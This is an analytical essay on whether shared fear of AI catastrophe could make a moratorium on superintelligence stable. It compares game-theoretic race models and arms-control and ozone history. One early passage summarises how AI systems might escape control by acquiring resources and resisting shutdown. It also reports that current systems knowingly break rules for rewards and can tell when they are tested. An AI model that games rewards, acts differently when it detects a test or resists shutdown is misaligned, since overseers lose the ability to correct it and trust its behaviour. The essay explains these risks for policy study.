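# Whether shared fear of AI catastrophe can outweigh the gains that restraint gives up

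## What does it mean for fear to outweigh what restraint gives up?

A restraint regime is an agreement or settled practice under which states or companies hold back from an activity they could pursue. Governments created such regimes when they phased out the chemicals that thin the ozone layer and when they renounced biological weapons in 1972. Some regimes have no treaty. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) give the example of anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, which the United States and the Soviet Union largely refrained from deploying on a tacit understanding. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that whether states comply depends little on legal form and far more on fear of retaliation in kind.

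Some of these regimes shape what their members do for decades, and others collapse within a few years. One explanation is that members of the lasting regimes had little forgone value, meaning the economic, military or political gain a member gives up by holding back. The rival explanation is that members also saw a mutual danger, because each believed that the activity could bring disaster on all of them. Forgone value can still matter under this explanation, but enough fear can hold a regime together even when that value is high. The dispute bears on artificial intelligence because some researchers and campaigners want a moratorium, an agreed halt to developing a specified kind of AI until stated conditions are met, while the leading countries and companies expect to gain a great deal by continuing.

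The political scientists Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, make the strongest case that states accept restraint only when they give up little by it. They reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. When states banned biological weapons, the nuclear powers already had something better, and British analysts judged that biological weapons would add almost nothing to the deterrent. When the superpowers agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, they had largely lost interest in putting them there. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences once such defences began to look workable. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI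 Governance*, sees the same pattern in the naval treaty of 1922, which Britain and America signed when Britain could no longer afford the arms race and America had little need for more ships.

Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue the opposite in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*. They claim that governance of dangerous technologies tends to follow the perception of extreme risk, citing nuclear arms control, environmental regulation and the ban on biological weapons. Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, makes a similar argument in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). He thinks a shared perception of threat may be enough to get even strategic rivals to negotiate, as it did over the ozone layer.

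The danger here is loss of control over superintelligence (ASI), meaning an AI system far better than humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work. Control is lost when an AI system acts against its makers' wishes in ways they cannot stop or reverse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains how this could happen. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, so developers do not know which goal a system has acquired. It may act differently outside the training environment. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off, so a very capable system would have reason to acquire resources and prevent shutdown. It could harm people without being hostile, by using up something they needed. Current systems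 already knowingly break rules to obtain rewards, and can often tell when someone is testing them. Whether a superintelligence would escape control remains uncertain, as Rendall and colleagues acknowledge.

### The basic comparison

On the simplest account, a state holds back when the disaster it expects to avoid is worth more to it than the gain it forgoes. The disaster avoided is the size of the loss multiplied by the fall in probability that the state's own restraint brings about:

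(*p*ₐ − *p*ₕ) × *L* > *V*

Here *p*ₐ is the probability of disaster if the state goes ahead, *p*ₕ the probability if it holds back, *L* the loss from a disaster and *V* the value the state gives up by holding back. All four are the state's own estimates and may be wrong. Both probabilities and *V* also depend on what it expects its rivals to do. Lamberth and Scharre describe governments making the same kind of comparison for weapons, weighing a weapon's perceived military value against its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruelty, indiscriminate effects and the power to destabilise.

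An example with invented figures shows the role of rivals. Countries A and B can each build a dangerous technology, and each would lose 1,000 points in a disaster. If neither builds it, there is no danger. The chance of disaster is 10% if one builds it and 12% if both do. A country that builds alone gains 50 points, and the other loses 60. If both build, each gains 10.

A country's fear of disaster affects its decision only to the extent that its own restraint can reduce the danger. If A expects B to hold back, A's restraint removes the whole 10% danger, which is worth 100 points, and gives up only 50, so A holds back. If A expects B to build, restraint lowers the danger only from 12% to 10%, which is worth 20 points. It gives up 70, because A would lose 60 instead of gaining 10. A therefore builds, even though it fears the disaster as much as it did in the first case.

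### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

The table below gives the results of that example, gains minus expected losses, with A's result first in each cell.

| Danger 10% if one builds, 12% if both | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −160, −50 |
| **A builds** | −50, −160 | −110, −110 |

This is a trust game, which game theorists also call a coordination game or stag hunt. Each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither side gains by changing course alone.

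Now cut the danger to a fifth and leave everything else as it was.

| Danger 2% if one builds, 2.4% if both | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −80, +30 |
| **A builds** | +30, −80 | −14, −14 |

The game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by building, no matter what the other does, but when both build, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A promise alone is no use, because each side would gain by breaking it. An agreement has to change what each side gains or loses by building, through penalties or payments. In a trust game, by contrast, each side mainly needs assurance that the other will keep its word.

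With these gains, one game changes into the other when a single builder creates a 5% chance of catastrophe. Below about 0.8%, both countries would rather race than hold back together, so neither would want an agreement. Above 35%, each does best to hold back even if the other builds. The prize is the same in every case, and only the danger the two countries perceive changes.

Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that people too readily assume AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its competitor to rush has good reason to rush too, since being first means a lower risk of extinction and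 a more favourable world order if humanity survives. But if the competitor is going slowly, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and the more favourable world order may well not be worth that.

He adds the qualification that players can hold false beliefs. A government that thinks the danger unreal (in the invented example, one that puts it below 0.8%) will race whatever others do and would not want even a slowdown that bound everyone. This makes the situation worse than either game. One such government is enough to rule out mutual restraint in a trust game, even if its rival sees the danger clearly.

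### Fear of the technology and fear of the rival

In the trust game, even when both sides see the danger, each needs to trust the other to hold back. In the first table, A does better to hold back only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do the same. If the loss from being left behind rises from 60 points to 260, A needs to be more than 83% sure, because it has more to fear from B even though the technology is no more dangerous.

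Fear of the technology therefore pushes a leader towards restraint, while fear of a rival who has it can push the same leader towards racing. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang about the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which ranked losing to an adversary as worse than risking nuclear war. Officials who reasoned that way about AI might accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind. Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, built a theory on the contrast between these two fears. His dissertation, described in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, covered atomic energy in the 1940s, the biological weapons ban and AI since 2014. He concluded that joint action against an existential threat fails when the great powers' fear of "the Other" exceeds their fear of the threat.

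Mistaken beliefs about a rival can also come true. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is racing to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep describing the situation as a race. For this reason, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their large data centres are and how capable their internal systems are. Each could then judge how close the other is to building something catastrophic.

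### Where the danger comes from

How fear works also depends on which part of an activity does the harm. Ozone-depleting chemicals did harm through ordinary use. Every leaking refrigerator added a little to a loss that everyone shared, so a country that stopped using the chemicals ended its own contribution to that loss.

Nuclear weapons do their worst harm in war. A state can own them for decades without catastrophe and gain security from them, so a government that dreads nuclear war may decide never to fire first and still want the bomb, perhaps even because of that dread.

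Developing superintelligence may itself be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues observe that many of the most severe risks from AI arise while developers are building it, and that rules on who may have the technology or how they may use it would not remove those risks. If loss of control can begin in the laboratory, a state cannot build the system and keep it safely in reserve as it would a warhead. A government convinced that it could be destroyed by the system it builds has a reason for restraint that no nuclear power has had.

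Two governments can both say they fear AI catastrophe but mean dangers that call for quite different agreements. Kritski and Almeida worry about what people will do with AI, above all in war, and say outright that they do not have in mind machines that decide to exterminate humanity. The danger they describe resembles the danger from nuclear weapons. A leader who shares their view has grounds to want rules on autonomous weapons but no particular grounds to stop building more capable systems.

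### Why the record is hard to read

Both sides of the argument cite the ban on biological weapons. Kritski and Almeida attribute it to alarm, while Emery-Xu and colleagues count it as a case where the powers gave up something they did not need. Both descriptions may be accurate. When danger is high and states give up little by holding back, both explanations predict restraint, so the ban cannot show which is right. The predictions differ when danger is high and states must give up a lot. If regimes last because their members give up little, states in that position should refuse to join, or leave once they see how much they are giving up. If fear can sustain a regime by itself, at least some of them should hold back and keep doing so.

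Lamberth and Scharre compare nuclear weapons with chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible, yet nuclear disarmament remains out of reach, while most states have given up chemical weapons and only pariahs occasionally use them. Lamberth and Scharre attribute the difference to the weapons' value, and conclude that arms control mostly succeeds for weapons that are not especially useful. The comparison is strong evidence that fear did not persuade the nuclear powers to disarm, but weaker evidence about other kinds of restraint, such as not using the weapons or not acquiring them. Only nine states have the bomb, and according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the vast majority of the others decided against acquiring it after weighing the pros and cons.

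The value of what restraint gives up is also hard to measure independently of the outcome. In hindsight, it is easy to assume that any weapon states gave up wasn't worth much, which makes it true by definition that states give up only what matters little to them. A fair test needs evidence of what governments thought the activity was worth before they gave it up. Fear can also reduce what restraint gives up. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), a blog post, attributes the compliance of China and India to a fund that made substitute chemicals affordable and had paid out over $4 billion by 2023. On this account, the countries that received the money complied because the fund reduced what they had to give up. But other countries had to pay, and they may have been willing to partly out of fear.

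### Would understanding the threat be enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that no state that understood the threat would race to build superintelligence. On the book's website, in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they say that people who expect a state to break a treaty are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some government might take that bet, but they think the real odds are far worse, because nobody is close to being able to direct a superintelligence and building one would be suicide. They point out that even North Korea, which defied international law to get nuclear weapons, has not used them.

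If leaders held this belief, the conclusion would follow, since a prize that nobody survives to enjoy has no value. The main difficulty is whether they will come to hold it, which Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge is an open question. Experts who have studied the danger closely disagree about its size, so a government could understand the arguments well and still settle on a probability that left the prize worth pursuing. Similarly, Rendall notes in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* that people disputed whether nuclear weapons were an existential threat when they were invented. North Korea did build the bomb, so its example supports the argument only if leaders come to see building superintelligence as equivalent to launching the missiles. Besides fear, Yudkowsky and Soares would rely on monitoring and, if necessary, military force against any state that keeps trying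 to build superintelligence.

The opposite view is that the gains from AI are too great for fear to change what the leading powers do. President Trump told reporters in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". Chatham House, a London policy institute, sees no incentive for the United States to constrain an industry in which it hosts many of the largest companies. Kritski and Almeida, despite their confidence in the power of fear, report that Washington and Beijing both recognise the risks of advanced AI and that neither is prepared to slow down. That could mean fear is powerless, but it could equally mean that leaders admit the danger and think it small. Chatham House still thinks this could change, though it expects that durable governance may come only after a crisis, once inaction clearly hurts politicians more than coordination does.

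Carlsmith's position is between the two. He thinks a well-coordinated world would delay superintelligence by at least a few years. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, he roughly calculates that delay is worthwhile if each year of it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks early safety research could easily achieve that reduction.

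Carlsmith is more worried about the real world. Advanced AI depends on specialised chips and large data centres, which inspectors can find, so he believes a large coalition could maintain a pause for a few years. He doubts that it could last for decades, because better algorithms would let a hold-out do more with less computing power, and governments can hardly verify that a rival has stopped looking for them. Restraint could also concentrate power dangerously in whoever enforces it, or cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states. He wants governments to start building the means to stop AI development, but accepts that they may later have good reason not to use them, even while a substantial risk of losing control of AI remains.

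## When do rivals who fear the same disaster do better to hold back?

The example of countries A and B used invented numbers to show that which game two rivals are playing depends on how much danger they perceive. Several researchers have built fuller models of the race to advanced AI, and their formulas give a rough idea of how afraid rivals would have to be to hold back. Their conclusions range from cautious optimism to the claim that fear of a shared disaster makes no difference. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about a side that waits.

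### A race that nobody can leave

The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the foundation for later work. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

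Cutting precautions makes a team more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would gain by changing alone. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster at equilibrium with *n* teams is 1 − μ/(*en*), and it reaches zero once μ is as large as *en*. Adding teams raises the risk. In a crowded race each team is unlikely to win, so its carelessness will probably never matter, but cutting precautions still improves its chances of winning as much as before.

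The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' progress raises the danger because teams can see when the race is close. A leader that is far ahead can take precautions, but one with a rival just behind drops them until the rival has nothing to gain by dropping its own. Teams that know nothing about anyone's progress cannot react to a close race, so they all choose the same level of caution.

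Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability counts for much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. Halving hostility (*e*) also lowers the chance of disaster, from 42% to 23% with two fully informed teams.

In this model, a team can be careful but cannot stop racing, and somebody always builds the AI. A disaster is also never worse than the victory of a hated rival. The model therefore explains what makes a race more dangerous once it is under way, but is little help in judging whether fear could prevent one.

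### Would a state want to enter the race?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind calls for an American superintelligence project: that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that governments are well informed and care above all about survival. They argue that a state with these beliefs should fear the race. A rival about to lose its nuclear deterrent would have reason to attack the project's data centres. A system able to overpower the armed forces of the great powers could also overpower its makers if they lost control of it. They would be more likely to lose control because so decisive an advantage requires capabilities to advance faster than methods of control. And if the makers did keep control, a handful of people would hold power that no court or legislature could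 check.

On this view, the race is a trust game. In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so an agreement could survive even if verification were quite imperfect.

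That low figure comes from payoffs in which mutual restraint is worth five times as much as winning alone. In another example from the same paper, the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%, and the chance that China will build one if America doesn't at 20%. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build. Calling the race a trust game therefore doesn't establish how much trust restraint requires, which can range from slight to nearly complete.

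The argument also leaves out a state that expects superintelligence to bring great wealth without military dominance. Such a state would have less to fear from building it and still have something to gain.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduced the choice to one comparison. They work at RAND, an American research organisation, and their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each of two countries develops it either at a normal pace or at an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to succeed gets *A* and the other gets *B*. At equal speeds each has a 50% chance of being first, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c*.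 The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

and in a trust game when *c* is the larger. Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating alone adds 30 percentage points to a country's chance of being first, which is worth 24. With *c* at 20 the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and with *c* at 30 they are in a trust game. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, likewise found that adding cumulative existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

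In the RAND model, a country won't slow down alone, however large the shared harm *c* is. Once one side accelerates, both suffer all of *c*, so the other avoids none of it by holding back.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary progress in the meantime. This makes restraint easier to sustain if a country earns more each round when both go slowly than when it accelerates alone, and harder if it earns less. They suggest that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, because the interim earnings then count for more. But by their own formula, that helps only if going slowly together earns more than accelerating alone, and companies that sell each new model probably expect to earn more by accelerating. Even when accelerating alone earns more, restraint can last if each country threatens to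 accelerate for good once the other does, AGI is far enough off, and both earn more from going slowly together than from racing together. Each must also be able to detect that the other has accelerated.

### How bad would the disaster have to be?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the most direct answer. In their model two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and the result depends on five quantities:

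- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard. It is zero when they are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, is how much worse off a state is if its rival gets superintelligence first, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is the loss each state suffers in a disaster, whoever causes it. A safe win counts as 1, so *C* = 3 means that the disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
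- Uncertainty, σ, is how far chance, as opposed to capability and speed, decides who wins.
- The safety level, *s*, is the probability that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

The 15% risk from racing is the authors' reading of surveys of AI researchers, whose median forecast for outright human extinction is often nearer 5%. The expected payoff of state *i* against state *j* is

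P(*i* wins) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*]

If the winning state keeps control, it gets 1 and its rival gets 1 − *W*. If the winner does not keep control, both states lose *C*.

When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% if the two are level. A state that races while its rival pauses gains a speed advantage *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ, and its chance of winning becomes *P*ᴿ = *P*/(*P* + (1 − *P*)exp(−*B*)). With σ = 0.1, *B* is 1.5, so if the states are level, racing alone raises a state's chance from 50% to 82% and leaves its rival with 18%.

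When *W* = 1, the loser gets nothing. If two states are equally capable and one pauses, racing raises the other's chance of a safe win from 50% to 69.5%, but it also raises the chance of disaster from zero to 12.3%. The gain is worth the danger only if *C* is below 19.5/12.3, or about 1.6. Above that, a state does better to pause if its rival pauses.

If the rival races, pausing achieves much less. It lowers the chance of disaster only from 15% to 12.3%, because the rival will probably win and will still be taking risks. It also cuts the state's chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18.2%. Giving up 24.3 percentage points of that chance to lower the risk of disaster by 2.7 points makes sense only if *C* is above about 8.9.

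The general formulas come from setting the payoffs for racing and pausing equal. Against a pausing rival, pausing is at least as good when

*P*ᴿ(1 − *s*)(1 + *C*) ≥ *W*(*P*ᴿ − *P*)

The left side is the expected loss from racing. A racer who wins and then loses control suffers *C* and also forfeits the prize of 1. The right side is the improvement in the racer's chance of winning, multiplied by what winning is worth compared with losing. Solving for *C* gives the threshold against a pausing rival:

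*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × [1 − exp(−*B*)] × (1 − *P*) − 1

The same steps give the threshold against a racing rival:

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × [exp(*B*) − 1] × (1 − *P*) − 1

Here *P* is the state's own chance of winning when both states make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues plot these thresholds as curves, and the values in this section come from putting numbers into their formulas. The results for equally capable states are as follows.

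| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, risk 15% | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| σ = 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |
| *W* = 0.7 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
| Risk 5%, same speed advantage | *C* above 6.8 | *C* above 32 |
| Risk 1%, same speed advantage | *C* above 38 | *C* above 171 |

Greater uncertainty favours restraint because racing adds less to a state's chance of winning. When uncertainty rises to σ = 0.2, a state that races alone has a 68% chance of winning, down from 82%. A smaller winner's advantage also favours restraint, because coming second is less bad.

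The perceived risk of racing matters most. A government that considers extinction a hundred times as bad as winning is good (*C* = 100) would pause alongside its rival even at a 1% risk, though it would not pause alone. But loss of control need not mean extinction, and a government that imagines a serious but survivable accident may put *C* at 2 or 3, which is enough for mutual restraint at a 15% risk but far too low at 5%.

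The last two rows hold *B* at 1.5, overriding the model's link between speed and risk. In the model, *B* equals (1 − *s*)/σ, so cutting the risk to 5% also cuts the speed advantage to a third. The thresholds would then be 2.9 and 5.2, and a government that came to think racing safer would be more willing to stop alone, which is hard to believe. Holding *B* fixed is the better test because a government that doubts the danger has no reason to think that racing gains it less time.

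### Four possible worlds

The two thresholds divide the possibilities into what Roussel and colleagues call worlds. For equal rivals with a 15% risk, both race if *C* is below 1.6 (Preemption). If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust game (Trust), where each does better to match what the other does. At *C* = 3, for instance, a state whose rival pauses expects 0.50 from pausing and 0.33 from racing, while a state whose rival races expects −0.19 from pausing and −0.03 from racing. If *C* is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever it expects the other to do (Safe Harmony).

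The fourth world, Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, appears only when one state has a clear lead. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice (Δ = 0.2, with σ = 0.1). It pauses even against a racing laggard once *C* exceeds about 1.4. The laggard has more reason to gamble, because racing while the frontrunner pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. It joins the pause only when *C* exceeds about 3.6, so Subversion occurs between those two values.

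A lead can still make agreement easier. With the lead in this example, mutual pausing is the only stable outcome once *C* passes 3.6, compared with 8.9 for equal rivals. The model therefore contradicts the hope that two powers will restrain each other best when neither is ahead.

Roussel and colleagues argue that expert warnings, polls and new government institutions are signs that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, but they don't think it has risen far enough. According to *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the paper, current investment and competitive rhetoric suggest that the major powers still see more to gain than to fear from racing. This is a reasonable reading, but the powers would behave the same way in the world of Trust if each expected the other to race.

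### When governments disagree about the danger

So far both states have held the same beliefs. Suppose instead that one puts the risk of racing at 15% and the other at 5%. The speed advantage is fixed, and everything else is as in the first row of the table. The states agree on *C* and disagree only about how likely a disaster is.

If *C* is below 6.8, both states race. The sceptical state would race even if its rival paused, and the alarmed state will not pause alone. At *C* = 5, two alarmed states could sustain a pause, so replacing one of them with a sceptic is enough to prevent it.

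When *C* is between 6.8 and 8.9, the states are in a trust game. Above 8.9, the alarmed state pauses whatever the other does. Since *C* is also above 6.8, the sceptic's best reply is to pause too. Mutual pausing becomes the only stable outcome, even though two sceptics with the same *C* would still be in a trust game and might race. One alarmed government can therefore bring about a mutual pause, but only if both regard the disaster as roughly nine times as bad as victory is good. Roussel and colleagues treat *C* as a fact that both players share. They expect the rationality of a moratorium to depend on differing beliefs about *C* and on what each side knows of the other's beliefs, but they do not say in which direction.

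Governments may also disagree about whose AI would be safer. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, shows that this sort of disagreement can turn fear into a reason to race. If a disaster would cost *D*, a state that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's gains an extra reason to deploy AGI first, worth

*D* × (π_self − π_rival)

where each π is the probability that the AI is safe. Tan's name for this is the saviour premium. Suppose that a disaster would be ten times as bad as the prize is good, and that a state thinks its own system ten percentage points more likely to be safe. The premium is then as large as the whole prize. Tan attributes such reasoning to the heads of several AI companies, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. If both sides reason this way, the more they dread the disaster, the faster each will try to get there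 first.

### If the rival will build anyway

Tan makes a more sweeping claim as well. In a race that has already begun, the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when rivals deploy, even if they trust each other's precautions equally. Let *V* be the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it and *S* the share of the value that goes to the follower. The expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

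follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The disaster term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Each state therefore wants to deploy first whenever *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], regardless of *D*. A larger *D* only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of cases in which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

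The algebra omits the case in which neither state deploys. Tan assumes the rival will go ahead at the same level of risk, so a state gains no safety by waiting. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan explains the disagreement with the RAND model similarly: RAND considers countries that can still choose whether to race, while Tan assumes the rival will accelerate.

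Tan's result is therefore compatible with a trust game. It describes the bad outcome of one, in which each side races because it expects the other to. Roussel and colleagues find nearly the same thing when the rival races, because pausing then lowers a 15% risk by only 2.7 percentage points. Tan's model is a good reason to doubt that fear alone will stop two states that are each certain the other will continue, but it does not show that they would abandon a pause once both had stopped and could see that the other had.

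### What a pause would cost

Roussel and colleagues' model makes favorable assumptions about a pause. When both states pause, one of them still eventually wins the race to superintelligence, with no risk of disaster, so each equal rival expects half the value of a safe win. The model includes the position a state may lose by stopping, but not the cures, growth or military power that everyone goes without in the meantime. It also leaves out the possibility that safety research fails and the pause never ends.

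A moratorium that left both sides without superintelligence might be worth much less than half a win. If it were worth nothing on the model's scale, racing against a pausing rival would remain attractive until *C* reached 5.7 at a 15% risk, instead of 1.6, and 19 at a 5% risk, instead of 6.8. Mutual restraint would still be possible, but *C* would have to be about three times as high. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, has the same thresholds because it treats a pause as nobody building and nothing changing. In that post, a mutual pause is stable at a 10% risk if disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good, and at a 1% risk if it is ninety-nine times as bad.

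The states in Roussel and colleagues' model also choose only once. The authors expect that in a game played over time, pausing would be rational until further safety work brought less benefit than getting ahead of the rival. They would also like to add a middle option, in which a state continues development but takes more care. They expect this option to be best in some narrow set of circumstances.

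The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has both features, though it is about two companies. Each can change its speed at any moment, from a full stop to a top speed of 1, while safety research advances at a slower constant rate *g*. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of the safety research, both face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, so a company that slows down gives up profits.

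Fudenberg and Koh use "pacing" to mean keeping to the speed of safety research. If both companies pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β). A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − *g*)α. Suppose these losses are 5% and 10% a year, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety research. If racing brings an annual risk below 5%, joint pacing cannot last. Between 5% and 10%, joint pacing and permanent racing are both stable. Above 10%, permanent racing is no longer stable, because a leader does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does.

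Restraint can last even though these companies care only about profit, which makes the result stronger than one that relies on public spirit. But the risk has to be large, and the companies must not have gone too far already. Once the leader is well ahead of safety research, it would give up so much by waiting for the research to catch up that it prefers to keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

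### Should rivals know how far ahead the other is?

The models conflict on secrecy. Roussel and colleagues, in line with Armstrong and colleagues, expect that a moratorium would be stable in more cases if rivals were less certain who is ahead. That would count against the recommendation in *The Closing Window* that America and China tell each other how capable their internal systems are.

Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion. When companies can see a rival's new capabilities only after a delay, a company that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. If the risk of disaster is moderate, restraint lasts only when that delay is short enough. If the risk is high enough, restraint lasts however long the delay is, and if the risk is low, restraint doesn't last even with a short delay.

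The two models differ because their players can use the information in different ways. In *Racing to the Precipice*, players set their safety levels once, so they can use knowledge of a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. In a continuing relationship, they can also use it to check whether the other side is keeping its word. The second model is closer to the situation of states that have an agreement or want one, but the older warning about transparency still applies to rivals with no prospect of an agreement.

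### More players, and the people inside each state

Roussel and colleagues list three further simplifications, including that they consider only two states. They expect that adding more states would make a moratorium rational in fewer cases, because extra teams usually raise the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

They also assume the race ends when one side builds superintelligence. The loser might still build its own, which would affect both the states' choices and the chance of disaster, though they do not predict in which direction. In a comment, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*'s author suggests that this could favour restraint. If the loser's uncontrolled AI could also destroy everyone, mutual pausing could become the only stable outcome when the risk is high. This assumes the winner's AI could not prevent the disaster.

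The model treats each state as one rational person, but Roussel and colleagues warn that a governing party also has to win elections, and in the United States the presidency is at stake every four years. The party's short-term choices may conflict with the country's long-term interest, so it could pass up a moratorium that would benefit the country.

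## Did the ozone treaty last because of fear or because it was cheap?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 provides historical evidence to compare with models of how afraid governments would have to be to accept restraint. The treaty, which obliges its members to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is probably the most successful restraint agreement in existence. It is also unusually well documented, because American officials estimated in advance both the harm they would avoid and the cost of avoiding it.

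### From a hypothesis to a treaty

The best known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). They are not flammable or toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and above all spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were stable enough to drift intact into the stratosphere, where radiation would break them up and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone for decades. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, and a 1% loss of ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases a year, according to a 1971 estimate.

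The legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and that in 1978 the government banned CFCs in all but essential sprays. Sunstein thinks people acted because skin cancer is easy to picture and because giving up a spray can is no hardship. Fear and the ease of giving up sprays therefore both favored restraint from the start.

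Europeans were less alarmed than Americans. Chemical companies warned of lost jobs, and most European governments adopted only voluntary codes. American concern weakened too. In 1982, members of the US delegation to international talks said they would not have banned CFC sprays if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then. The next year, when the US government began to press for international controls, it asked other countries to copy its aerosol ban, a step that would have cost Americans little or nothing more.

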